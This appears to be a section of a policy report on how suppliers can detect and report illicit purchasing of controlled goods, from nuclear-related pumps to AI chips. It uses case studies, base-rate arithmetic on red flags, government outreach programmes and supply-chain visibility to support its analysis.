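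The sales agent in Singapore had one email from a Dubai trader asking for pumps and repair kits, an ordinary request for such a trader. The agent could not have known that the same email had gone to Germany that day, or that a Pakistani company had sent the same list there two days earlier. The Dutch and French agents were in the same position. Staff in Germany might have noticed something, because the list for set 2 arrived there three times under two names. But Albright and colleagues imply that more than one German agent received it, so perhaps nobody there saw all three.

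The manufacturer had its sales offices forward suspicious enquiries to one export control office at headquarters, which kept them in a single database. Once the emails were together, the office saw the pattern immediately. It looked at who the traders were, whether they named an end user, which sales offices they had written to and how often they had repeated their enquiries. It paid little attention to the pumps, since buyers of this kind often ask for items that are not on any control list.

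Each of these signs could be innocent. A buyer may write to five offices of the same company to find the lowest price, and two traders may send the same list because a refinery has asked both to bid. The combination is harder to explain innocently. However, Albright and colleagues do not say whether the office already suspected Company A before October. If so, the pattern was easier to spot than the table suggests.

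The system also depended on the sales agents, because the database held only what they forwarded. Somebody in Singapore had to notice something odd in an email that looked unremarkable and pass it on. The manufacturer tried to solve this by training its staff and sending the export control office's advice back to them. A company could instead send every enquiry to headquarters, which would catch more but give headquarters far more to read.

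Albright and colleagues call the traders' method a barrage. The traders expected most sellers to ignore them, so they wrote to as many manufacturers and sales agents as they could and hoped that one would answer. Each extra email improved their chances, but also gave more evidence to anyone who compared the emails. Despite the refusals, both companies were still looking for suspect items in 2007 and 2008.

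### Splitting the orders

A buyer can make orders harder to compare by using several names and suppliers. *Iranian Entities' Illicit Military Procurement Networks* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) describes an American indictment that accused a group of Dubai firms of buying electronics for Iran. Four of the firms shared one address and the same two managers. The managers allegedly made each firm look like a small customer by dividing the orders among the four.

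Central review could have caught some of this. One of the four firms allegedly ordered 7,500 microcontrollers in January 2004 through the Amsterdam subsidiary of an Arizona company, and 5,000 more in July through the same company's Dublin subsidiary. A New Jersey supplier also had a chance to spot a suspicious order in 2007. It sold tilt sensors to a Malaysian firm that named the University of Malaysia as the end user, and some months later sold the same model to a British firm that named the University of Manchester. According to the indictment, both firms were buying for the same Iranian company, and one of its executives had told the Malaysian firm that it could name "any other company as end-user that you think is better than this". A phone call to either university might have revealed that it was not the end user.

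Most of the other orders went to unrelated American companies, so central review at any one of them would not have connected the orders.

### Why most alarms are false

The pump manufacturer estimated that smuggling networks sent less than a tenth of one percent of its enquiries. The true share could be higher, because a company cannot count the illicit enquiries it failed to detect. But if the figure is even roughly right, a company that checks every enquiry for warning signs will mostly flag honest customers. Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it tests for is very rare, which is known as the base-rate problem.

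As an example with invented figures, suppose a company receives 10,000 enquiries, of which 10 are illicit, and flags every enquiry from a recently founded trading company. If this catches 80% of the illicit enquiries and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, the company will have flagged 8 illicit enquiries and about 500 honest ones. Only about one flagged enquiry in 63 is illicit. At half an hour each, checking them all would take one person more than six weeks.

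The company now checks for a second sign, that a different firm has sent the same list of goods. Suppose this is true of half the illicit enquiries and 1% of the honest ones. If the two signs are independent, about 4 true alarms and 5 false ones remain. Nine enquiries are few enough to investigate properly, and nearly half of them are illicit. However, the company has now missed six of the ten illicit enquiries.

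The same result comes from multiplying odds. Before any check, the odds that an enquiry is illicit are 10 to 9,990. Each sign multiplies the odds by its frequency among illicit enquiries divided by its frequency among honest ones:

(10 ÷ 9,990) × (0.80 ÷ 0.05) × (0.50 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.8

This means there are about four illicit enquiries for every five honest ones. A duplicate list multiplies the odds that an enquiry is illicit by 50, and a recent founding date by only 16. A recent founding date appears in more of the illicit enquiries, but a duplicate list is stronger evidence because honest customers so rarely send one.

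The multiplication works only if the signs are independent, and many are not. Suppose the company checks for a missing website instead of a duplicate list, and the sign again appears in half of illicit enquiries and 1% of honest ones. New companies are much more likely than old ones to have no website. In the worst case, all 100 or so honest customers without a website are among the 500 the company already flagged for being new. It then has about 4 true alarms and 100 false ones. The missing website has multiplied the odds by only 2.5, because it mostly repeats information the company already had from the founding date. A reviewer who counts red flags without asking whether they have a common cause will be too confident.

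A careful buyer can remove several warning signs at once by taking over an old company with a decent website and a believable end user.

Illicit enquiries are also often connected to one another. In 2006, eight or nine of them came from only two traders. A company that keeps its enquiries in one place and recognises one as illicit can search for the same sender or the same list and find the others. Such a search might find the six that the screen missed in the example.

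### The official red flags

Export authorities publish lists of signs of a suspicious order. BIS has had one since at least 1996, and its *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* now has 29 entries. The first dozen apply to almost any goods. Besides the signs in the converter example, they include vague delivery dates, an abnormal shipping route, and a product that does not fit the buyer's line of business, such as several sophisticated lasers for a small bakery.

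BIS does not say how often honest customers show each sign, so companies cannot do the calculation above for the signs on its list. Some signs must be common among them, since "little or no business background" describes every new firm. The list also omits identical enquiries to several sales offices, which exposed the buyers in 2006.

BIS guidance gives companies a reason to set up central review. BIS can treat what one employee knows as the knowledge of the whole firm, so an export control office takes a risk if it leaves a suspicion with the sales agent who had it. BIS wants senior staff to evaluate such information, and says that a company with no procedure for this may be blinding itself.

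For several later entries, the seller has to compare a new customer with an old one. BIS tells companies to be suspicious if a new customer shares senior managers with a firm on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. It gives the same warning about a new customer who asks for something the seller originally designed for a firm now on that list. These are probably strong signs, because few honest newcomers would show them. Often only the supplier can recognise them, since it knows what it sold before and to whom.

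In May 2025 BIS published eleven more red flags for advanced chips and the servers that contain them, in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Several concern addresses:

- The customer gives only a home address for more chips than one person could use.
- The end user's premises are a virtual office, a law office or a shipping company.
- The customer's address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list.
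- The purchaser's address is in a country for which the chips need a licence.
- The named recipient is a business, such as a mail centre or freight forwarder, that would not normally need many chips.

Other warning signs concern the customer's background. The customer may have bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or far more since. It may have almost no presence online, or its English website may differ suspiciously from its site in another language. The seller may not know where the chips will be installed, or whether the customer's parent company is headquartered in China.

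The last two red flags concern data centres. One is a site that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips. The other is a company that rents out computing power but cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS recommends getting a written statement from the data centre and, as best practice, visiting it or sending an independent auditor. It advises extra scrutiny of sites of 10 megawatts or more.

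BIS has since put more weight on ownership. In September 2025 it added a red flag about customers whose owners are on the Entity List, and then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. In mid-2026 BIS confirmed that the chip controls apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) therefore advises exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners, even for customers outside China. In November BIS required chip exporters and data centres to check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The same rule abolished the category of controlled AI model weights, which made an older red flag that depended on it obsolete.

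### Do the signs work for AI servers?

Some of the old warning signs clearly appear in recent cases involving AI chips. Morrison Foerster summarise charges against ALX Solutions, a California company founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips ALX sold. ALX allegedly named freight forwarders as the final recipients and took payment from firms that received no goods. In another case, prosecutors say smugglers ordered AI chips through a Florida company called Janford Realtor, whose name suggests a real estate business with no obvious need for them.

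These cases support the red flags less strongly than they appear to. BIS wrote the May 2025 list in response to smuggling schemes it had already found, so the list would be expected to fit schemes from the same years. Careless smugglers are also more likely to be caught. The cases don't indicate how many honest buyers show the same signs, or how many smugglers show none.

The red flags about buying history are probably the least useful. One applies to customers that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, and another to those that did but have bought many more since. Demand for AI chips has boomed since then, so the two together cover nearly every growing customer. They may help a seller decide whom to question first, but on their own they are weak evidence of diversion.

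Other signs lose their value because a front company for AI servers can be much more substantial than a two-person trading firm. It can hire engineers who know exactly what they want, run a real data centre, place repeat orders and pay on time, and it does not need to send the same email to five sales offices. It may even have help inside the seller. US prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server vendor Supermicro of a $2.5 billion diversion scheme, which the co-founder denies (Fortune, 2026).

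Sellers of AI servers have one advantage over the pump manufacturer, because they have few large customers and those customers' orders are worth a great deal. Suppose a vendor has 200 large customers, two of them illicit, and the 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example still applies. The vendor would wrongly flag about ten honest customers, and it could afford to visit them all. But the screen might no longer catch 80% of the illicit ones, because a large front company has the money to avoid the obvious signs.

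The most promising new sign is the capacity of the customer's data centre, because power and cooling are expensive to fake. For example, if each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 10-megawatt site can run about 6,700 chips. A customer with such a site could order 5,000 chips without raising suspicion, but another 5,000 three months later would bring the total above what the site can run. The seller will notice only if someone adds the orders together, including any placed through other vendors or distributors. This is the same problem as with the Singapore sales agent, but spread over several companies, and a later section covers what each of them can see.

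Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company under US investigation, shows how hard the check is. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, cites press reports that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, buying $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS describes the company's ownership as opaque, with possible links to China. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in November that Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

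Megaspeed's data centres were real, at least in part. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* puts the company's imports at 136,000 chips, more than half of them from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but reports that Nvidia staff who visited the data centres saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips. An Nvidia official said Nvidia had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the stored chips accounted for the rest. If those figures are right, confirming that Megaspeed had a working data centre would not have revealed the gap. The visitor also had to count the chips and compare the total with everything Megaspeed had bought. Even a large gap would not prove diversion, since a growing company may store chips while it waits for buildings and power.

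Unlike a pump, a chip can serve a customer in another country, so counting chips does not reveal who uses them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power remotely. Many honest data-centre operators could therefore have had Chinese customers when BIS made uncertainty about users a red flag in May 2025. The guidance was aimed at the narrower case of a seller who knew that the chips would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

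Now that large-scale rental to Chinese companies needs a licence, honest operators have a strong reason to know where their customers are headquartered. Fewer honest operators should therefore be unable to say, which would make a failure to answer a stronger warning sign. A seller may still be unable to check the answer. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence threshold counts computing power across linked data centres, and the seller may have supplied only one of them. The operator may also take on Chinese customers long after delivery. The rule covers that change of use too, but the evidence would be in the operator's customer records, and nothing about the original order would have been suspicious.

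## How do governments seek supplier reports, and what do they do with them?

Several governments run outreach programmes to brief companies and ask them for supplier reports. The United States publishes the most about its programmes, but Britain and Germany seem to have given companies more in return, at least for nuclear goods. All of these governments are much vaguer about the results. BIS, for example, publishes the number of its convictions and end-use checks, but not how many began with a supplier's report.

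### American company visits

BIS agents visit manufacturers, exporters and freight forwarders individually. In *Avoid Kicking the Hornet's Nest*, an article for company lawyers, Carlson and Huneke cite more than 1,700 such visits in fiscal 2023. The agents come to explain the rules, but what a company tells them can start an investigation. At least one case that ended in a guilty plea began with information a manufacturer gave during a visit. Carlson and Huneke warn that BIS may also use the information against the company that supplied it.

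BIS makes more specific requests through Project Guardian. According to its *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), it asks a company to look out for a particular buyer or for enquiries about a particular item. If either appears, the company should refuse or at least suspend the order and call the local BIS field office. BIS can therefore learn of an enquiry while the buyer is still waiting for an answer. In fiscal 2023, BIS opened just over 35 Project Guardian leads, about one for every fifty visits.

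The Department of Homeland Security has its own programme, Project Shield America, run by the investigations arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE's *Counter-Proliferation Investigations* describes agents giving presentations to makers and exporters of arms and sensitive technology, explaining export law and asking for help in stopping illegal purchases. ICE's *Project Shield America*, an archived page from 2020, also invites academic researchers to take part. ICE presents the programme as still running but does not say how many visits agents have made. The cases it lists include ones involving firearms, military drawings and laser welding machines for Russia's nuclear industry, but none involving AI chips.

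FBI agents also visit companies, usually as part of their counter-intelligence work, and ask them to report suspicious approaches. A manufacturer of sensitive goods may therefore have contacts at three agencies. The agencies are supposed to pool what they learn at the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which President Obama created by executive order in 2010. Homeland Security leads it, BIS and the FBI each provide a deputy director, and 24 agencies have representatives there.

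Project Guardian can cover AI chips because BIS enforces the rules that apply to them, but it is unclear how often BIS has used it for this purpose. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists the May 2025 guidance on chip diversion among the year's actions, but gives no figures for outreach visits or Project Guardian requests. In *Protect U.S. Critical and Emerging Technology*, BIS had set a target of reaching at least 2,500 companies, foreign governments and other parties by September 2025. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) found that the agency's public engagement on export controls declined over that period. In testimony to Congress, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), Peters, the head of BIS enforcement, promised more outreach to business as new money arrived.

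Many of the chips pass through Southeast Asia, where the American approach is different. Dorawa and Wallace (2023), in *Lessons Learned from Industry Engagement in Export Controls*, interviewed six specialists who had worked for the American programmes that help other countries with export controls. They found that these programmes seldom approach individual companies. Instead, the programmes train the host government and invite whole industries to large events, such as a 2022 seminar in Singapore. This is a cheap way to teach the rules, but it is unlikely to produce many supplier reports, because a sales manager with doubts about a customer probably won't raise them in front of competitors.

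Companies can also report without being asked, through an online form. PolicyRisk's *Report Export Rule Breakers*, a summary of an official notice from February 2026, gives BIS's estimate that 660 respondents submit information about possible violations, at 2 hours and 50 minutes each. This is a paperwork estimate that includes companies disclosing their own violations, so it is not a count of supplier reports.

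### Germany, Britain and the Netherlands

Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, knew of only three countries where government and industry systematically exchanged such information: Britain, Germany and the United States. They preferred the British and German systems, in which intelligence agencies, sometimes including the foreign intelligence service, handle contact with companies.

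British officials kept in touch with more than 2,000 companies, trade associations and academic institutions by telephone, email and personal visit. These contacts told them about suspicious enquiries from unknown buyers, and about enquiries and orders from buyers the officials already distrusted. They also gave technical advice. For example, an intelligence officer looking at an order for vacuum pumps may need an engineer to explain what the pumps could be used for.

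In Germany, intelligence officials met periodically with key company staff and told them in confidence which trading companies, technical specifications and end users to watch for. Companies voluntarily reported suspicious enquiries and received guidance on them. This was a great change from the 1980s, when the German licensing office answered the tritium trader's question about Pakistan as a paperwork matter.

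The Netherlands, which Albright and colleagues did not include, does similar work. Its civilian and military intelligence services have a joint counter-proliferation unit that briefs companies and asks them about suspicious purchases, and Dutch customs has a specialist team for strategic goods. All three European systems developed to counter the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The figure of 2,000 British contacts is from 2013, nine years before the first AI chip controls, so it does not show how many chip distributors or server vendors are among them today.

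### The IAEA's programme

A national programme may see only some of a buyer's enquiries, because the buyer can write to manufacturers in several countries. In the vacuum-pump case, the enquiries went to Germany, France, the Netherlands and Singapore, and were linked only through the manufacturer's own database. If they had gone to four unrelated companies, four governments might each have held one email. The IAEA is one of the few bodies that could compare them.

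The International Atomic Energy Agency began trying to track nuclear purchasing networks after Libya's secret weapons programme was exposed in 2003. According to Tarvainen, the agency had picked up weak signs of the programme before then but did not know whether they mattered. Its inspection system dated from the late 1960s and centred on declared facilities. In the 1990s the agency widened it to look at each state as a whole, but Khan's network did not belong to any one state. In November 2004 the agency set up the Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit in its safeguards department, which carries out inspections. The unit brought together everything the agency knew about purchasing networks, investigated known ones and looked for others. It was also meant to keep records so that an analyst who came across a trading company in 2009 could find out whether it had turned up in 2004.

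The outreach programme followed in 2006. The IAEA generally needs the support of a company's government before it can approach the company, so it first asked governments, one at a time, to share information voluntarily. It had contacted some 20 states by the end of 2007 and promised these governments strict confidentiality. Tarvainen wrote in 2009 that "several" were providing information on licence denials and unfulfilled enquiries, which are requests that companies received but did not fill.

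Even an unfulfilled enquiry is useful to the IAEA, because the agency's main job is to check whether states have declared all their nuclear activities. If a state says it has no enrichment programme but a trading company there keeps asking for centrifuge-grade vacuum pumps, the agency has a reason to look more closely. The evidence is limited, because the company may be buying for another country.

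The secretariat had wanted more than a series of bilateral arrangements. It proposed that the agency's Board of Governors ask every member state for information from commercial suppliers, as well as information on exports of specified equipment and non-nuclear material and on licence denials and enquiries. The proposal went to Committee 25, set up to consider how to strengthen safeguards. Although supplying the information would still have been voluntary, the committee was unable to adopt this or any other specific recommendation.

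The failure probably mattered most in countries that never joined. States with specialist manufacturers and strong export controls are the most likely to volunteer enquiries, and Khan's network had already responded to pressure by moving some of its production to Malaysia. A formal request from the Board would have given the agency grounds to ask, though it would not have created competent export authorities there. The IAEA also did not regularly receive the licence denials that Nuclear Suppliers Group members share among themselves.

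The programme was still producing enquiries in 2014, when Marinova described the help of "several" member states. Tarvainen had used the same vague word in 2009, and there is no public figure more recent than the 20 states contacted by 2007. The trade analysis continues. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* follows an analyst who compares states' declarations with trade databases, industry websites and the agency's own aid projects. If something does not match, the agency can question the state or send inspectors. Mead does not mention supplier enquiries, perhaps because they were promised confidentiality or have become a minor source. AI chips are outside the agency's remit.

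### After a report arrives

Suppose the maker of frequency converters in the earlier example reports the trading company's email to BIS or its European equivalent. The authority would first compare the email with what it already has, such as other supplier reports, old licence applications, export declarations and perhaps intelligence. The telephone number may be more useful than the company name, which is easy to change.

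Enforcement agents have little time to follow up supplier reports. BIS's *FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the average agent's load at 26 cases and another 19 leads. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked for 669 positions in place of 299. An agent with that workload has little reason to pursue an email about sixty converters, since it involves no shipment, no licence and quite possibly no crime. BIS has said that it will add questions to its online form, which should help it to sort the tips. But more outreach without more agents would mainly add to the backlog.

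If the report seems credible, the authority can warn other sellers. BIS does this through four kinds of letter or request, each placing a different burden on the company that receives it.

| Notice | What BIS tells the company | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-list letter | These foreign parties may be diverting goods, whether or not you have dealt with them | Look for red flags and resolve any it finds |
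| Project Guardian request | Watch for this buyer or for enquiries about this item | Suspend or refuse the order, call BIS, and resolve the red flag before any sale |
| Red-flag letter | Your customer may have illegally passed on goods of a type you sold to it | Resolve the red flag before filling another order |
| "Is informed" letter | You now need a licence for these goods, buyers or destinations | Apply for the licence |

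The information in these notices can come from sources other than suppliers. BIS took the names in its first supplier-list letters, sent in March 2024, from commercial trade data on goods reaching Russia. But a government could pass on a supplier's report in the same way, with the reporting company's name removed.

A private warning protects only the companies that receive it, so a manufacturer without a letter could go on selling to a trader that its competitor had just been told to avoid. The 2024 letters named nearly 700 foreign suppliers, and a BIS spokesperson declined to say why the agency had not published the list, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024). There are good reasons not to publish it, since some of the firms may be innocent and the guilty ones would learn that they needed a new name. BIS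 partly made up for not publishing the list by recommending a public database, compiled by a British group, that contained many of the same names.

### The case for naming traders

The Institute for Science and International Security had argued for years that Washington should tell companies which trading firms to avoid, as Britain and Germany did. In *Case Study*, Albright and Stricker supported this argument with the indictment of Nadeem Akhtar, a Pakistani living in Maryland. Prosecutors accused him of buying American goods for Pakistan's nuclear programme between 2005 and 2010.

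In October 2005 Akhtar allegedly asked a company in North Dakota for 100 dosimeters, which measure radiation exposure. They were for the Chashma nuclear power plant in Pakistan, but he said the customer was in the country of Georgia. The company asked for details of the end user and told him he would need to contact the Georgian company directly if the dosimeters were going abroad or to a nuclear plant. An associate then advised Akhtar to split the order and use different buyers' names. The following July a wireless company in Illinois bought 100 dosimeters from the North Dakota company, and that autumn it bought another 200. Akhtar allegedly shipped them to Dubai, with one invoice describing them as calculators and another as pagers.

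Albright and Stricker believe that regular contact with the government would have prevented the sale. This is plausible because a wireless company has little obvious use for 300 dosimeters, and an official who knew about the first enquiry might have connected it to the later order. A list of suspect trading companies would have helped less on its own. The indictment does not suggest that Akhtar owned the Illinois firm, and a list would have included the firm only if someone had already noticed what it was doing.

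Another of his alleged purchases is a stronger argument for sharing names. A Tennessee company sold him two radiation counters after he supplied an end-user certificate from a Pakistani institute with a history in the nuclear programme. The institute was already on official warning lists, but Albright and Stricker note that its role was not widely known. A telephone call from an official would probably have been enough to stop the sale.

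The most useful names are often secret, and Albright and colleagues reported that American intelligence agencies doubted they had the authority to share them with companies. They proposed that the Export Enforcement Coordination Center release single items of intelligence to the company concerned, which would face criminal penalties if it passed them on. They also wanted companies to be immune from civil claims when they reported a customer, as banks are. Through Project Guardian and the 2024 letters, BIS now does part of what they proposed by naming suspect parties to companies at risk. A company that goes ahead after such a warning can no longer say that it did not know.

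### Checks, stings and prosecutions

If the goods have already shipped, the authority can order an end-use check. BIS completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS checks fewer than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (Commerce OIG, 2026). With so few checks, BIS needs to choose shipments carefully, and a supplier report could guide that choice. But a separate audit by the inspector general found weaknesses in how BIS picked high-risk shipments, recorded the results of checks and followed up possible violations.

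Even when an agent has done the hard part and found a suspicious shipment before it leaves the country, the check can fail if the agent asks the wrong person about it. In April 2008 a Commerce Department agent emailed Akhtar about some industrial abrasives he had bought in Texas, which were still at a freight forwarder in Virginia. An associate in Pakistan gave Akhtar an answer, and Akhtar allegedly told the agent that the abrasives were for a shipyard workshop in Karachi. They left Virginia in May and went to Chashma.

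Agents can instead let the deal go ahead under their control. They may track disabled goods to the buyer, as they did with PerkinElmer's spark gaps, or pose as a seller and collect evidence. Albright and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the United States was the only major supplier country to run such stings against purchasers of dual-use nuclear equipment. Occasional cooperation between companies and ICE had led directly to successful stings, typically starting well before anyone placed an order. The method requires a supplier willing to keep negotiating, perhaps for months, with someone it believes to be a smuggler.

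As a last resort, governments can put the buyer on a public list, such as the Entity List, or prosecute. In fiscal 2025, BIS investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies. BIS also issued 455 warning letters, detained 705 shipments and seized 232. The convictions cover many kinds of exports, including firearms for Mexico, as well as some drug offences. There is no breakdown by source, so it is unclear how many of these cases began with a supplier's report.

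### What companies hear back

Companies that report a suspicious buyer commonly complain that they never find out what happened, so they can't tell whether their report led to an arrest or was never read. Officials often have good reasons to say nothing. The investigation may still be running, the evidence may be secret, or the buyer may turn out to be innocent.

The lack of feedback also makes later reports worse. As the earlier example with invented figures showed, the value of a warning sign depends on how often it appears in illicit and in honest enquiries. A company can use its own customers to estimate the rate among honest enquiries. To estimate the rate among illicit ones, it needs to be told which of the enquiries it reported were illicit, and usually only the authority can know that. A company that has reported fifty enquiries and heard nothing cannot tell whether it is reporting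 too many, too few or the wrong ones, and it may well conclude that the work is pointless and stop.

Officials could give suppliers some feedback while revealing little. They could say that a trading company is already known to them, or that they have no objection to the sale, without explaining why. German officials appear to have done something like this when they advised companies on enquiries the companies had sent in. Such feedback still carries risks, because a salesperson who suddenly breaks off negotiations may alert the buyer, and "no objection" can be wrong.

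A company that reports its own violation, by contrast, learns how the matter ended. In a May 2026 notice, BIS lists the possible outcomes: a statement that no action is warranted, a warning letter, a proposed charge with an attempt to settle, a formal charge, or referral to the Justice Department for prosecution. The list includes no reply to a supplier that has reported someone else.

Albright and Stricker thought that mistrust was already keeping companies from giving the American government useful information. Companies faced growing penalties for mistakes about end users, got little help in identifying them, and suspected the motives of officials who came to ask questions. More than a decade later, Carlson and Huneke warned about what to say on a visit, which suggests that this suspicion remains.

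### Stopping a network or watching it

Even an authority that takes a report seriously may decide to do nothing visible, because a buyer whose purchase is blocked learns that one route has closed and tries another. By waiting, the authority may find the other suppliers, the money and the real end user. Those who favored waiting won the debate over Khan, which Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official on proliferation until August 2001, described to the Los Angeles Times as "do you stop it now or do you watch it and understand it better".

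The intelligence agencies had another motive. Acting on information can reveal where it came from, and the National Security Agency worried about losing an expensive collection system or a crucial source. Acting on a supplier's report can likewise expose the supplier. If a buyer has approached only two manufacturers and customs seizes the goods a week later, the buyer will have a fair idea who reported it. Warning every manufacturer in the industry has a similar effect, since a buyer refused by five companies on the same day will probably guess why.

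Waiting had serious drawbacks. Libyan officials later said that Khan's network delivered plans for a nuclear warhead in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after the agencies had begun to suspect the sales to Libya. The network also destroyed evidence while the agencies waited. It realised that it was under surveillance and began shredding papers and deleting emails in the summer of 2002, more than a year before the seizure of the BBC China. There are still serious arguments for the policy. Its defenders say that patience brought down the whole network and persuaded Libya to give up its programme, and some officials add that they did not know enough to act in 2000 and 2001.

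Waiting makes most sense when the goods are harmless on their own or when agents have disabled them, as with the spark gaps. It makes much less sense for goods that are useful on arrival, such as servers full of AI chips, because the buyer can use them while agents watch.

### Two British informants

The cases of two British companies that sold to Iraq in the late 1980s show how badly an informant can fare. The Commons Trade and Industry Committee examined the first case in a 1992 report, and Sir Richard Scott, a senior judge, covered both in the public inquiry he completed in 1996.

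Walter Somers, a forging company in the West Midlands, had an order for large steel tubes from Space Research Corporation, the firm of the Canadian gun designer Gerald Bull. The tubes were supposedly for the petrochemical industry. The managing director, Rex Bayliss, thought they looked more like gun barrels, and in 1988 he took his suspicions to a local MP, Sir Hal Miller. Miller contacted the Department of Trade and Industry, the Ministry of Defence and an intelligence agency. He later told Parliament that the company had offered either to withdraw from the contract or to carry on so that the authorities could trace the tubes.

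The government took up neither offer. Officials treated the approach as a licensing question and told the company it did not need a licence, much as the German office had done with tritium. The tubes were for a prototype of Iraq's "supergun", a cannon with a planned barrel more than 150 metres long. Customs did not step in until April 1990, when it seized parts of the full-size gun at a dock on Teesside. Another British company had made them. Customs then charged Peter Mitchell, who had become managing director of Walter Somers, and dropped the case that November.

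Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry, was a more ambiguous informant. Iraqi interests had owned it since 1987, and it was selling Iraq computer-controlled lathes that could make shells and fuses. Its export sales manager, Mark Gutteridge, told the Security Service (MI5) about Iraq's arms factories and what they were buying. Paul Henderson, the managing director, later gave similar information to the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). The reports were good, and by early 1988 officials knew that British machine tools were going to munitions plants. The government still let the existing licences stand, partly because revoking them might have exposed the source.

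Customs investigated the exports separately. In 1991 it charged Henderson and two colleagues, Trevor Abraham and Peter Allen, with deceiving the government about what the machines were for. They argued that the government had known all along, partly because Henderson had told it. Ministers signed certificates to keep the relevant documents out of court, but the judge ordered the government to release many of the documents. The trial collapsed in November 1992, after the former trade minister Alan Clark admitted under cross-examination that the official account of the machines' civilian use had been misleading. Scott concluded that Customs should never have brought the prosecution.

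## What do chipmakers, server vendors and distributors know about their end customers?

Walter Somers made the steel tubes and dealt with the firm that ordered them, which gave its managing director grounds for suspicion. Makers of AI chips are often further from the buyer. Nvidia and AMD sell many of their chips to companies that build them into servers, and those companies may sell through a distributor and a reseller. Each seller knows its own customer well but usually knows much less about that customer's customers. The data-centre operator knows most about who uses the chips, but in a smuggling case it may lie about this.

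### From the factory to the data centre

In a hypothetical case, a data-centre company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, orders 100 servers with eight Nvidia chips each from a reseller in Kuala Lumpur. The reseller buys from a distributor in Singapore, and the distributor buys from a server vendor.

Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer that also produces AMD's most advanced chips, makes them. Other contractors mount them on boards. These companies can trace a chip to a production batch, which may later help to date it. They deliver where Nvidia tells them to and have no commercial reason to ask about later destinations such as Johor.

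Nvidia has its contract with the server vendor, the vendor's order for 800 chips and a record of their serial numbers. It may also have heard of the Johor company, because chipmakers often ask what project the chips are for when they have more orders than chips or when a customer wants a discount. But if the vendor bought the chips for stock before the Johor company placed its order, Nvidia will only have a record of a bulk delivery to a familiar customer.

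According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia relies on companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise to make servers with its chips, and these companies sell to data-centre operators directly or through intermediaries. The server vendor fits the chips, so it can record which chip went into which server. Without that record, someone who found a chip in Shenzhen could trace it to the vendor but not to a particular order, such as one from Johor. The vendor may also have a delivery address and an end-user statement.

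The vendor got the statement from the distributor, which got it from the reseller, and nobody at the vendor has spoken to the Johor company. In a direct sale, the vendor's staff would have spent weeks discussing power, cooling and payment with the company.

The distributor knows the reseller's payment record and where it sent the crates, unless the reseller collected them. Of the sellers, only the reseller has met the customer. It may be a small firm with no export specialist, and this order may account for a large share of its annual profit. A dishonest reseller can invent the Johor company, and every seller further up the supply chain will then hold consistent paperwork about a customer that does not exist.

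As with the frequency converters, an installation visit or a repair request could expose the lie. But many operators install servers themselves or hire a local contractor, and a visit only confirms where the servers were that day. A smuggler can hide the servers' location from the vendor by keeping spare parts, using an independent repair shop or routing returns through Johor. The vendor could also check whether the customer has reported any failures, since some of 800 chips running day and night will normally fail within a year. A customer that reports none may do its own repairs, or it may no longer have the chips.

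Many servers can also send fault reports to the vendor over the internet. The customer decides whether to switch this on, and operators of secure sites often leave it off. The reports typically reveal a network address, which is an unreliable indicator of the server's location because the operator can route its traffic through another country.

A seller could not reliably learn from any of these records that the Johor company had sold 40 of the servers to a dealer or moved them to another building. The records also would not show that the company was renting the rest by the hour to a firm in Hangzhou. Even the operator may not know the real user, because its tenant may be re-renting the computing power.

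### How Nvidia describes its customers

Nvidia distinguishes between direct and indirect customers in its report for the quarter ending 26 July 2026. Direct customers buy from Nvidia itself and include server vendors, distributors, system integrators (which assemble complete installations), and some cloud companies and AI developers. Indirect customers buy Nvidia's products through a direct customer, mostly a system integrator or a distributor.

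Nvidia can add up its direct sales from its own invoices, but it estimates its figures for indirect customers from purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. A specification can presumably help identify the customer when a large cloud company orders a server design that nobody else uses.

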